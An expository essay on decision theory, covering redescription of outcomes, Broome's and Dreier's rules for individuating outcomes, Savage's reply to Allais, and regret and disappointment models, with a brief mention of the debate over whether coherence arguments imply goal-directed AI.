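With three kinds of fruit, four menus offer a real choice: the three pairs and the full set of three. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one fruit from each menu. Someone with a strict ranking of the fruits can behave in only six of these ways, one for each ranking, so the theory rules out the other 18. Once the outcomes include the menu, all 24 are acceptable, and the theory no longer rules out any of them.

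We can do something similar with prospects. Suppose that an agent can rank all her prospects, and that a function V represents the ranking by giving higher numbers to the prospects she likes better. V doesn't have to be an expected utility. It could measure the best prize she might win, or how well the prospect's name rhymes with hers. Now include the prospect in each of its outcomes, and let the utility of getting z from prospect p be V(p), whatever z is. If p yields z₁ to zₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

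p₁V(p) + p₂V(p) + … + pₙV(p) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) × V(p) = V(p),

because the probabilities add up to 1. She therefore ranks her prospects by expected utility.

*Partition Dependent Expected Utility* (Scholz and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) mentions this construction as the trivial case of a more general model. They note that its only testable implication is that the agent's preferences form a ranking that numbers can represent. This still excludes the circular preferences over fruit, but including the menu in the outcome would remove that restriction too.

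It can produce very strange utilities. To fit Allais's choices, we could let V be 2 for P1 and Q2 and 1 for Q1 and P2. Every outcome of Q1 then has a utility of 1, whether the agent wins 500 million francs or nothing. Someone with these utilities who had chosen Q1 wouldn't care which ball came out of the urn. The regret defence is much more believable, because on that defence she would still rather win.

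*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) applies a similar construction to the philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility theory, which lets agents be sensitive to risk in a way the standard theory doesn't. The post redescribes outcomes in terms of the acts that produce them, so that anyone who follows Buchak's theory also ranks acts by their expected value.

The last construction uses histories. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation she could reach. Give a complete history a utility of 1 if she follows the policy at every step, and 0 if she ever departs from it. Following the policy then guarantees her a utility of 1, and nothing can do better. (After a single mistake, every continuation is worth 0, so anything goes. To avoid this, we can instead give her a point for each step at which she follows the policy, with later points counting for less so that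 the total stays finite.)

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, used this idea to criticise the argument that advanced AI systems will probably have coherent preferences and will therefore pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals in the worrying sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the point, since a coherent agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever it actually did above every other history.

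Later replies mostly do not dispute the proof but question how much follows from it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, claims that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect pressure toward such behavior, a weaker claim than that coherence entails it.

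The proof works only if utility can depend on whole histories. Suppose instead that utility can depend only on the state of the world at noon tomorrow, and that an agent chooses between two buttons, one that will leave a light on at noon and one that will leave it off, with everything else the same. If she strictly prefers "on" when she walked to work and "off" when she took the bus, no such utility function fits her, as long as how she got to work makes no difference to the rest of the world at noon. So the construction shows that coherence rules nothing out unless there is some limit on what utility can depend on, but a fairly modest limit is enough for it to rule out some preferences.

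### Testing the theory with other assumptions

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that expected utility theory rules out no behaviour on its own, but replies that the same is true of many respectable scientific theories, which we can test only together with background assumptions. We often have good evidence about what people believe and want. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are.

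If one of them leaves her queen where her opponent can take it for nothing, the theory and these assumptions lead us to look for a trap. If there is no trap, she overlooked the threat, didn't want to win, or failed to act on what she knew and wanted. We can investigate each explanation separately, for instance by asking whether somebody paid her to lose.

Astronomers reasoned in this way when Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. They supposed an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later tried the same explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but found no planet. The supposition was reasonable both times because they could test it by looking for the planet. By contrast, if the only evidence that someone wants to pick the banana from exactly this menu is that she picked it, then saying she has that desire only restates what she did.

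Choices can also provide evidence about one another. When the agent disliked manipulation equally in every rigged offer, accepting one offer settled what the agent should do about others. The polite guest is an even clearer case, because with three slices of different sizes, only one of the 24 ways of choosing fits her goal. She has to take the small slice from any pair that includes it, and the medium slice from the other pair and from all three. So expected utility theory can make very definite predictions when we combine it with a definite goal, even though it allows all 24 ways of choosing when we don't know the goal.

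But when a construction includes the menu or the prospect in the outcome, each outcome belongs to only one menu or prospect, so we can't infer anything about other choices from its utility. To make such inferences, we have to assume that something stays the same between choices, as the dislike of manipulation did, and expected utility theory doesn't supply that assumption.

Scholz and Troccoli Moretti's general model sorts lotteries into groups and lets the utility of an outcome depend on which group its lottery belongs to. The model becomes the trivial construction if every lottery has its own group, and ordinary expected utility theory if all lotteries share one. Between these extremes, independence still applies within each group. They also assume that if two lotteries in one group are respectively as good as two in another, mixing each pair in the same proportion gives two equally good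 mixtures. So an agent can treat some lotteries differently, but the theory still excludes some choices, and how many it excludes depends on how finely we sort the lotteries.

### Can it still give advice?

Tversky also called the theory empty as a source of norms, and the comparison with astronomy doesn't answer that part of his complaint, because astronomy doesn't offer advice to the planets it describes. Someone who wants to know whether his choices in Allais's problem are a mistake isn't helped by hearing that they would be fine for a person with suitable desires.

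An adviser can give more useful advice if the agent tells her what he wants. Suppose he insists that he cares only about money and wouldn't mind regret or risk. No utilities for sums of money fit both of his choices, so he has to change one of them or admit that he cares about something else. Expected utility theory doesn't settle which he should do. He has to work out whether he minds, for example, turning down a sure gain, or whether he misjudged the probabilities.

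Weirich (2016), in *Risk as a Consequence*, argues that the right choice between narrow and broad outcomes depends on whether we evaluate options using only the agent's preferences, or also using probabilities and utilities that we define independently of those preferences. If utilities merely summarise her preferences, she has to rank her options before we can calculate anything. For example, in the construction that gives every outcome of p the utility V(p), we can't find the utility of winning 500 million francs from Q1 until we know how she ranks Q1, which is what she would be asking about if she were undecided.

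But utility might instead measure how strongly she wants something, as a fact about her that doesn't depend on what she chooses. She could then get even a single choice wrong. She might also know how much she would like £20 and how much she would hate to go along with a manipulator, and still be unsure whether to accept an offer that has a 30% chance of being rigged. Multiplying the utilities by the probabilities would give her an answer she didn't already have. Economists who take preferences to be only dispositions to choose can't defend the theory this way, because they have no separate facts about desire to compare with the choice.

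The unrestricted theory can still guide people who know what they want and roughly how much they want it. But it can't show that Allais's prudent chooser is mistaken, as Savage and Raiffa wanted to do. If he says he cares about having had a safe alternative, an adviser who holds the unrestricted view can ask whether he is sincere, but she has no grounds for telling him to stop caring.

### Wanting not to maximise

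*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes an exercise on an extreme case of the freedom to care about anything. A person's strongest basic desire is to not maximise expected utility, and her only other basic desire is to be free from pain. The reader has to decide whether she should bang her head against the wall.

Suppose the pain lowers her utility by 1 unit, and choosing an option that doesn't maximise expected utility raises it by k units, where k is greater than 1. If leaving the wall alone has the higher expected utility, it is worth 0, since she feels no pain but fails to get her main wish. Banging her head then doesn't maximise expected utility, so it is worth k − 1, which is more than 0 and contradicts the assumption. If banging her head has the higher expected utility, it is worth −1 while leaving the wall alone is worth k, which is also a contradiction. The two options can't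 be tied either, because both would then maximise expected utility and she would prefer the painless one.

Adding a third option, such as tossing a coin to decide, doesn't help. Whichever option ranks highest would lose the k units because it ranks highest, and any lower-ranked option would gain them.

If k is less than 1, there is no contradiction. Leaving the wall alone is worth 0 and banging her head is worth k − 1, which is negative, so she should leave the wall alone even though doing so maximises expected utility. The contradiction arises only when her wish not to maximise is at least as strong as her wish to avoid pain.

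The three constructions prove that every pattern of behaviour fits some utility function, but not that every combination of desires yields one. If she does bang her head, her behaviour fits, for example, the utilities of someone who likes pain. But no consistent utilities express the desires she actually has, so she has no expected utilities to compare, just as in the case of the penalties for risk that never settled.

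## The view that only some differences may count

If an outcome can include anything the agent cares about, expected utility theory on its own forbids no pattern of choice. The philosopher John Broome finds this unacceptable, and thinks it must be irrational to count some differences between outcomes, however much somebody cares about them. He argued for this in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), using the example of a man called Maurice.

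### Maurice's holidays

Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. He explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the redescription formally by splitting "home" into "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering". Maurice then has an ordinary ranking, with home instead of Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

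Unfortunately, this one split would reconcile any other preferences between the holidays with transitivity just as well. There are three pairs of holidays, so if Maurice is never indifferent, he could have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of preference. Six fit a ranking of the three holidays, and the other two are cycles. After the split, the pairs form a chain: home instead of Rome is compared with Rome, Rome with mountaineering, and mountaineering with home instead of mountaineering. Whichever outcome he prefers in each pair, some ranking of the four outcomes fits, so transitivity allows all eight patterns.

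Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer the home at the top of his ranking to the one at the bottom. But he can never choose between them, because one is available only when the alternative is Rome and the other only when the alternative is mountaineering. Broome calls a preference practical if the agent could face the choice. So transitivity no longer limits Maurice's practical preferences at all.

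Now suppose reason requires him to be indifferent between the two homes. He prefers "home instead of Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so by transitivity he should prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Since he should be indifferent between the two homes, he should also prefer "home instead of mountaineering" to mountaineering, but he doesn't. So he violates either transitivity or the requirement to be indifferent. Broome calls such a rule a rational requirement of indifference, and he concludes that transitivity can limit what people choose only if there are such requirements.

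In another version of Broome's restriction, we split an outcome in two only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward isn't such a difference, "home" remains a single outcome and Maurice's preferences are cyclic again. Broome doesn't say whether Maurice is irrational. He claims only that some differences must fail the test, since otherwise a person could excuse any cycle by splitting outcomes.

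Broome's target is a view that goes back to David Hume, who thought that a man isn't unreasonable merely because he would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger. A moderate Humean accepts any single preference and criticises only combinations that don't cohere, while an extreme Humean accepts those combinations too. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. A requirement of indifference forbids a specific preference, such as one for the first home over the second, and a Humean can't accept that. But without such requirements, she has to allow every pattern of practical preferences, so she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", as Broome writes in a passage that Mamou quotes.

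### Four rules for splitting outcomes

A rule about which differences count has to keep the axioms plausible while leaving it possible to break them. If the rule distinguishes too few outcomes, the polite guest and Machina's mother count as irrational, and the axioms no longer seem like requirements of reason. If it distinguishes too many, nobody can break the axioms, so nobody deserves credit for satisfying them.

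Philosophers have proposed at least four rules. One is Broome's restriction on splitting, described above, and another is Gustafsson's slight revision of it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Two others come from remarks by James Dreier and Philip Pettit, which Lara Buchak turned into explicit principles. Baccelli and Mongin compare her versions with Broome's.

| Whose rule | Two outcomes are different if and only if |
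|---|---|
| Broome | they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one |
| Gustafsson | reason does not require indifference between them |
| Dreier | the agent actually prefers one |
| Pettit | they differ in a property that the agent wants or wants to avoid |

The first two rules give different results only if it is sometimes irrational to compare two outcomes. Suppose we must choose between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, and these goods are so unlike each other that it would be a mistake to prefer either or to call them equally good. No preference between them is then rational, so by Broome's rule they are the same outcome, which is absurd. Gustafsson's rule treats them as different outcomes, because we aren't rationally required to be indifferent between them.

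Gustafsson also considers whether his rule could treat plainly different outcomes as the same. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can tell one from three. If reason requires her to be indifferent between cups she can't tell apart, one lump is the same outcome as two, and two is the same as three, so one is the same as three. Yet she may sensibly prefer one of those cups to the other. Gustafsson replies that she can tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart indirectly, because the three-lump cup tastes different from the first but not from the second.

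Pettit bases his rule on a theory about what moves people to choose. Mamou illustrates it with John, who wants to go to the cinema tonight. His mother hoped to spend the evening with him and would be disappointed if he went. Going therefore has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. On Pettit's account, these properties explain what John does, so we must use everyday psychology to identify the outcomes before we can apply decision theory.

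Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is separate from Dreier's, because the properties somebody wants are just her reasons for the preferences in Dreier's rule. The two rules can differ when properties cancel out. If John is indifferent between seeing the film with his mother disappointed and staying at home with her happy, these are two outcomes under Pettit's rule and one under Dreier's. But both have the same utility, so the difference doesn't affect any calculation.

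The important division is therefore between Broome's and Gustafsson's rules, which we can apply only if we know what it would be reasonable to prefer, and Dreier's and Pettit's, which require us to know what the agent actually prefers.

### Manipulators and discounts

All four rules can accommodate the agent who takes £20 when a die set the split but refuses it when a stranger rigged the offer. She prefers the £20 from the die, and helping a manipulator to profit is a property she wants to avoid, so the rules of Dreier and Pettit allow the two outcomes to count as different. Broome and Gustafsson would have to ask whether her preference is reasonable, and it surely can be. She might refuse out of self-respect, or because she doesn't want such schemes to be profitable, and it would be very odd for reason to require her to be indifferent.

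Gustafsson is less tolerant of a similar-looking dislike, that of having been the victim of a money pump. He thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. By the time the victim gets the last offer, she can no longer keep what she had without paying. That loss is a sunk cost, and he sees no reason for her to care about it. His argument doesn't count against the agent who refuses the rigged £20, because the stranger gets his £80 only if she accepts, so she can still stop his scheme.

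The next preference is harder to justify. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for £20. One labels it £20, and the other labels it £25 with a £5 discount. A shopper knows that no shop has ever charged £25 for this kettle, so she can infer nothing about its quality or future prices from the discount. She would buy the kettle in the second shop but not in the first. If the outcome of buying is just "a kettle and £20 less", her choices conflict, because she treats this outcome as better than not buying in one shop and worse in the other.

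Nothing about the kettle or her bank balance depends on the word, so rationality seems to require her to be indifferent to it. Under Broome's or Gustafsson's rule, we therefore presumably can't split the outcome, and she is inconsistent.

By Dreier's rule, the answer depends on her preferences. We could test them by showing her both offers at once and raising the price in the second shop to £21, after a supposed discount of £4. If she still buys there, and understands what she is doing, she wants the discount label and is willing to pay £1 for it. Buying the kettle with the label and buying it without are then different outcomes, and her choices are consistent. But if she buys the cheaper kettle, she probably never wanted the label and was influenced by it only when she saw one price at a time. Buying with and without the label then count as the same outcome, and her original choices conflict.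 Pettit's rule gives the same verdicts, since it depends on whether carrying the label is a property she wants.

So the rules disagree about a shopper who really cares about the word, but agree about one whom the word merely misled. Most people who respond to framing, the way their options are worded or presented, are probably more like the second shopper. In the best-known experiment, which Mamou discusses, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. The subjects first choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. They then choose between letting 400 die for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Most people prefer the certain option in the first choice and the gamble in the second, although both choices offer the same numbers of survivors with the same probabilities.

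I suspect that few of these people would, on reflection, want 200 survivors and 400 deaths more under one description than under the other. If so, even Dreier's rule does not justify their choices. Mamou, more cautiously, points out that we can call the subjects inconsistent only if we assume that they care about nothing except deaths and survivors, and that "not die" means the same to them as "be saved".

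A defender of Broome has a different problem, explaining what makes a preference rational. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish two senses of the word. In the thin sense, a preference is rational if it coheres with the agent's other attitudes. The shopper who would pay for the label could be fully coherent, so if Broome means the thin sense, his rule excludes hardly anything. In the thick sense, the desires behind a preference must also be justified. That excludes the label, but applying the rule to the polite guest, for example, then means asking when politeness is appropriate, and perhaps even what justifies it as a social institution. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who takes Broome to mean the thick sense, objects that it is hard to find an independent basis for this notion of rationality.

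I don't think this objection is fatal, because people agree about many cases. Hardly anyone would say we must respect a preference between identical kettles at identical prices. But the rule will be least useful in the disputed cases, which we would most like it to settle. Two people who disagree about whether it is reasonable to mind giving up a sure gain will also disagree about whether Allais's prudent chooser has violated an axiom.

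### Whose reason is it?

Dreier has a different objection to Broome's rule. Suppose another man has the same preferences as Maurice but hasn't noticed that they form a cycle, and doesn't care what anybody thinks of his courage. There is a possible reason for his preferences, but it isn't his. Dreier thinks this man is irrational, and that we can't show he is rational by inventing an unusual preference for him.

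This is right, but the man may still violate transitivity under Broome's rule. The rule determines which outcomes we may distinguish, and we then have to look at the man's actual preferences among them. If he is indifferent between the two homes, he violates transitivity even when we count them as different outcomes, by the same argument as before. Somebody could reasonably prefer one of the homes, but it doesn't follow that this man does.

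Dreier's own test is to ask Maurice about a choice he could never face, between staying home when the alternative was Rome and going mountaineering. If he cares about looking like a coward, he should prefer staying home, because in that outcome he never turned down the mountains. Dreier holds that Maurice's cycle is rational if and only if he has this preference.

Mamou argues that it is neither. He invents Mauricette, who has the same cycle for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her ranking, from best to worst, might be Rome instead of mountaineering, then mountaineering, then home, then Rome instead of home. She has no reason to rank home instead of Rome above mountaineering, so she fails Dreier's test, although her preferences make as much sense as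 Maurice's. A third character, Alanis, is like Mauricette but happens to pass the test, because she enjoys the relief of avoiding homesickness by not going to Rome more than she enjoys skiing. Mamou thinks her answer still doesn't identify what justifies her cycle, since what is peculiar is how she sees Rome and home.

These cases are a problem for Dreier's question but not for the rule that Buchak drew from his work. That rule has us split outcomes wherever the agent has a preference, so we split "Rome" for Mauricette and "home" for Maurice. Mamou objects that this more general rule is too demanding, because people would have to compare many impossible pairs before they could claim to be rational. But Maurice can be consistent without being able to prove it, just as he can have consistent beliefs without checking them all against one another.

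Dreier's approach lets the moderate Humean avoid Broome's dilemma. Without forbidding any single preference, she can say that two people who make the same choices may differ in rationality, because one has preferences that explain the choices and the other doesn't. But she has to accept Broome's point that no pattern of practical preferences is irrational in itself, and to rely on facts about what people want that their choices may never reveal. Many philosophers are happy to rely on such facts. Economists who think that preferences are only dispositions to choose can't, so Broome's argument is much more troubling for them.

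### Where to put the blame

Schwarz rejects the rules of Broome and Gustafsson because he would blame the desire, not the choice, as with the mug made on a Tuesday. The shopper who pays £21 for the labelled kettle wants the label, knows how to get it and does so, yet if the label can't make a difference to the outcome, she has wasted £1.

This counts against only one of Broome's two proposals. If we refuse to split the outcome, we misdescribe what the shopper is doing. But we could instead split it, give the labelled kettle a higher utility, and say that she violates a rational requirement of indifference. That criticises her desire but not her pursuit of it, as Schwarz recommends. We would still have to decide whether such requirements belong to decision theory or to some other account of what is worth wanting. Schwarz would keep them out of decision theory.

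Mamou defends the Humean by drawing a similar boundary in a different place. In his view, any description of a decision problem comes with an implicit claim that it includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. If an example has the agent betting on coloured balls, we are meant to assume that she doesn't also enjoy looking at some of the colours. Decision theorists take the claim for granted and work out what would be consistent if it were true.

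Maurice's choices can be described in two ways, with staying home counted as one outcome or as two. His preferences are irrational if the first description includes everything he cares about, but not if the second does. The descriptions can't both be right, but decision theory doesn't determine which to use. Mamou concludes that Broome has made a kind of category mistake, because moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences once we have described the problem, and so neither allows nor forbids restrictions on how we describe it. He suggests that a separate theory of representation should determine which descriptions are admissible.

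Jeffrey's theory might seem to avoid the issue, because in it the utility of a proposition doesn't depend on how finely we divide it. Suppose Maurice gives a utility of 3 to staying at home without looking like a coward, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering and 0 to staying at home and looking like a coward. If he knows only that he will stay at home, and thinks there is an even chance that he will look like a coward, then staying at home is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Taken at face value, this puts "home" between Rome and mountaineering, so there is no cycle.

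But Maurice knows the alternative when he makes each choice, so he can reply that he was evaluating home with or without the appearance of cowardice, not "home" in general. Mamou thinks that if Maurice was supposed to take "home" at face value, he misunderstood the question, which isn't a failure of rationality. So Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle which description to use either.

I find only part of this defence convincing. Mamou is right that we can't tell from the axioms whether a description has left something out. But Broome was asking whether Maurice is rational, and we can't answer that without choosing a description. If the theory of representation requires only that the description capture what Maurice cares about, it amounts to Dreier's rule. If it also rules out some of his concerns as unreasonable, it contains the requirements that a Humean wanted to avoid. Mamou admits that an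 argument against Humeanism could still succeed at this earlier stage, and says he set out only to show that the formal theory doesn't provide one.

### Savage changes his mind

Over lunch at the Paris conference of May 1952, Allais presented Leonard Savage with the two choices between gambles, and Savage gave answers that violated his own sure-thing principle. By the time he published his theory in 1954, he had changed one of those answers. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he came to change it.

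Savage restated the problem with 100 lottery tickets in place of the balls and prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. In his version, Q1 and Q2 both pay nothing on ticket 1 and the larger prize on tickets 2–11. At lunch, Savage had preferred P1 to Q1 and Q2 to P2.

He now reasoned that if one of tickets 12–100 came up, it wouldn't matter which gamble he had picked in either choice. So he could concentrate on the first 11 tickets, where the two choices looked exactly alike. In both, he had to decide whether to give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he still preferred P1 to Q1, but he now preferred P2 to Q2 as well.

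Dietrich and colleagues test this against Broome's later work on reasoning. Broome doubts that people can become rational just by believing that rationality requires something of them. Someone may be convinced that her preferences ought to satisfy an axiom and still be unable to reason her way to satisfying it. Dietrich and colleagues find that Savage avoids this difficulty because he never argues from the axiom. He reasons roughly that he would rather have P2 if one of the first 11 tickets comes up, that the choice makes no difference if any other ticket comes up, and that one of the first 11 might come up, so he would rather have P2. Each step is about the gambles themselves, and the conclusion seems right to him.

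This reasoning gives Savage a new preference for P2 but doesn't remove his old preference for Q2, because in Broome's theory reasoning can create attitudes but can't delete them. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the old preference faded by itself once Savage saw the two side by side. Savage described something similar elsewhere in his book, writing that when he notices a cycle in his preferences, he finds that at least one of them is no longer a preference. He admitted, though, that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his old answers.

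Savage believed that he had corrected an error. But he could also have restored consistency by keeping Q2 and switching from P1 to Q1, so we need to know why the preference for Q2 was the mistake. He illustrated his answer with a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56. The man can have it with a radio for a total of $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car, and he realises that he has made an error.

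This is another case of framing, and Dietrich and colleagues think the same psychology may explain both examples. An extra $93.85 seems small compared with the price of a car but large on its own. The difference between a 90% and an 89% chance of winning nothing seems small, while the difference between a 1% chance and no chance seems large. The first comparison makes Q2 attractive, and the second makes P2 attractive. But Savage never explains why the second comparison is the correct one. A man who is annoyed every day by the silence in his car might conclude that his mistake was imagining buying the radio separately.

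Dietrich and colleagues draw a lesson for economists who want public policy to correct people's errors by those people's own standards. If somebody chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, we may know that something is wrong without knowing which choice to correct. Savage found his own error by noticing that he identified with one preference rather than the other, and an outside observer can't do that for him.

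Savage's argument also assumes that getting nothing on ticket 1 is the same outcome in Q1 as in Q2. Otherwise the two choices are not exactly alike on the first 11 tickets. Savage seems to have seen no difference between the outcomes. When he explained why people are drawn to the original answers, he mentioned the small risk of missing a large fortune and the nearly equal chances in the second choice, but not regret at having turned down a sure gain. If those were the only reasons for his own preferences, Dreier's rule gives no reason to split the outcome, and Savage was right that he had to change something.

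Someone who minds giving up a sure $500,000 would reject Savage's argument at that point, because for her ticket 1 is worse in Q1 than in Q2. Under Dreier's rule she can keep both of her original preferences, but under Broome's she can keep them only if it is reasonable to mind. Savage didn't mind, but that is no evidence that minding is unreasonable.

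## The view that outcomes should be left as they are

Savage and Allais both left the prizes as they were. Savage gave up a preference by changing his answer to Allais's second choice, while Allais gave up the axiom. Anyone who refuses to redescribe outcomes has to give up one or the other whenever a reasonable-looking choice breaks a rule. Both options are uncomfortable, so defenders of coarse outcomes need a good reason not to redescribe them.

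### Predictions about goods

Economists want to leave outcomes as they are so that their theories can be tested. If utility depends only on money, an agent who accepts £20 when a die set the split will also accept £20 when a stranger rigged it. The agent who dislikes manipulation will refuse the £20 in the second case, and an economist can find that out by making her both offers. But if he may add the rigging to the outcome after seeing her refuse, her refusal can't count against his theory. Paul Samuelson made this point about his own work in 1952. He wrote that if he answered every failure of an axiom by moving to "a space of still higher dimensions", people could fairly call his theories "irrefutable and meaningless" (quoted in Faria 2016, *Time, Hope, and Independence*).

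Faria lists three proposals for keeping outcomes coarse, two of which distinguish them by more than money. Allais would distinguish outcomes only by their money prizes, Machina by physically observable differences, and Sen by anything in the world outside the agent's mind. Machina and Sen could presumably both accept that a loaded die makes a difference to the outcome, but not that a pang of regret does.

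An economist who describes outcomes only as amounts of money has to say either that the agent is wrong to refuse the rigged £20 or that utilities for money don't describe her preferences. The second answer is much more plausible, but he then needs another model.

### Three charges against redescription

Baccelli and Mongin leave prediction aside and ask whether one can defend the axioms as requirements of rationality by redescribing outcomes. They think one usually can't, because redescriptions tend to be incomplete, logically trivial and unconnected to the rest of decision theory.

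The usual treatment of Allais's choices is incomplete because it adds regret only on ball 11. If one of balls 1–10 comes up, someone who chose P1 or P2 gets 100 million francs but could have had 500 million, which ought to annoy a person prone to regret. If this annoyance lowers her utility by s, the regret she needs on ball 11 to prefer P1 rises from 10k − 11 to 10k − 11 + 10s, where k is the utility of 500 million. When k is 1.15, for example, an annoyance of 0.1 raises the regret she needs from 0.5 to 1.5. So we can't tell whether regret explains her choices until we have filled in the whole table.

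Baccelli and Mongin's charge of triviality is that even a single, well-motivated redescription saves the axiom only by making it irrelevant. This differs from the emptiness objection, which was that redescription can excuse anything. Once "0 with regret" and "0 without regret" are different outcomes, the sure-thing principle no longer applies to Allais's two choices, so they don't violate it. Baccelli and Mongin would like the redescribed principle to imply that someone who prefers P1 to Q1 also prefers Q2 to P2. They compare the usual defence to dismissing a failed experiment because the conditions for the law didn't hold, which may be true but doesn't explain the result.

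This is a lot to expect of an axiom, since transitivity doesn't explain why anybody prefers Rome to mountaineering either. In the redescribed Allais case, the agent's utilities explain her preferences, so the explanation is only as good as our reasons for assigning her those utilities. The remaining charge therefore has force, because economists have developed theories of regret and disappointment, but people who write "with regret" in a table rarely use them.

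### Regret, ball by ball

Baccelli and Mongin therefore test the redescription by replacing the label with a theory. They start with a rule called minimax regret. For each option and each state, the agent works out how much better she could have done in that state with another option. She then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regrets in Allais's choices are:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
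|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | u(500) − u(100) | 0 | 0 |
| Q1 | 0 | u(100) − u(0) | 0 |
| P2 | u(500) − u(100) | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0 | u(100) − u(0) | 0 |

The rows for the first choice are identical to those for the second. The agent therefore chooses P1 and P2 if 500 million is not much better than 100 million, and Q1 and Q2 if it is. She never makes Allais's choices, and she always obeys the sure-thing principle, because she has nothing to regret in states where both options pay the same. Rules that use the average regret instead of the largest have the same consequence.

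So the label "0 without regret" is wrong for Q2, at least if regret means comparing what she got with what she would have got. On ball 11, P2 would have paid 100 million, just as P1 would have. Someone might still blame herself more for turning down a certainty than for losing one gamble when another would have won. But then she is troubled by having turned down a safe option, which a ball-by-ball comparison doesn't register.

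Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 regret theory yields Allais's choices only because they assume that separate draws settle the two gambles. With separate urns, there is a 0.89 × 0.10 = 8.9% chance that P2 pays nothing while Q2 pays 500 million, which is the worst thing that can happen to someone who chose P2. This cannot happen when a single ball settles both gambles.

In a simple version of the idea, the agent scores each pair of results by how glad she would be to have the better one. She gives 1 to having 100 million instead of nothing, 0.05 to having 500 million instead of 100 million, and 1.2 to having 500 million instead of nothing. The last score is larger than the other two combined because missing out by a lot bothers her disproportionately. She weights the scores by their probabilities and picks the gamble with the higher total.

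In the first choice, P1 scores 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and Q1 scores 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so she takes P1. With a single ball, P2 and Q2 get the same two scores, so she takes P2. With separate draws, P2 wins alone with probability 0.11 × 0.90 = 0.099, so it scores 0.099. Q2 wins alone with probability 0.089, and both win with probability 0.011. Q2 therefore scores 0.089 × 1.2 + 0.011 × 0.05, or about 0.107, so she takes Q2.

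Baccelli and Mongin count this as a breach of the sure-thing principle, but it would be more accurate to call it a breach of independence. With two urns, a state is a pair of balls, and we can't turn the first choice into the second by changing a prize that both options share. The sure-thing principle therefore doesn't connect the two choices, but independence does, because it depends only on the probabilities of the prizes, which haven't changed.

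Regret theory also gives up transitivity. Suppose that three balls are equally likely to be drawn. Gamble A pays 0, 100 and 500 million on balls 1, 2 and 3, B pays 100, 500 and 0, and C pays 500, 0 and 100. With the same scores, A beats B by 1.2 to 1.05, because it wins by a wide margin on ball 3 and loses by less on each of the others. B beats C and C beats A by the same totals. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derives a form of the theory from axioms much like Savage's, with transitivity removed and some of the others strengthened. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, argue that, in a generalised version, nobody can use such cycles to bankrupt the agent.

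### Disappointment

Disappointment comes from comparing a result with the other results the same gamble might have had. In a model that Baccelli and Mongin simplify from David Bell's work, the agent compares her prize with the gamble's average prize. If her prize is lower, her utility falls by d(shortfall), an amount that increases with the shortfall.

| | Average prize | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
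|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | u(100) | u(100) | u(100) |
| Q1 | 139 | u(500) | u(0) − d(139) | u(100) − d(39) |
| P2 | 11 | u(100) | u(100) | u(0) − d(11) |
| Q2 | 50 | u(500) | u(0) − d(50) | u(0) − d(50) |

Baccelli and Mongin say that a very prudent agent, who picks the gamble with the better worst case, will choose P1 and Q2. They are right about P1, but she would choose P2 over Q2, because the worst case is better for P2, at u(0) − d(11), than for Q2, at u(0) − d(50).

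In this model, an agent who weights every entry by its probability can still make Allais's choices. For example, let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million be 0, 1 and 1.5, and let d(x) be 0.01 times the square root of x. Then P1 is worth 1 and Q1 about 0.983, while P2 is worth about 0.080 and Q2 about 0.086. Without disappointment, Q1 would be worth 1.04 and she would choose it over P1.

With these numbers, disappointment lowers the value of Q1 by about 0.057, and ball 11 accounts for only 0.001 of this. Nearly all the rest comes from balls 12–100, on which she wins 100 million francs but is slightly disappointed because the average was 139 million. A table with "disappointment" written only on ball 11 would omit almost everything that drives her choice, as the charge of incompleteness suggests.

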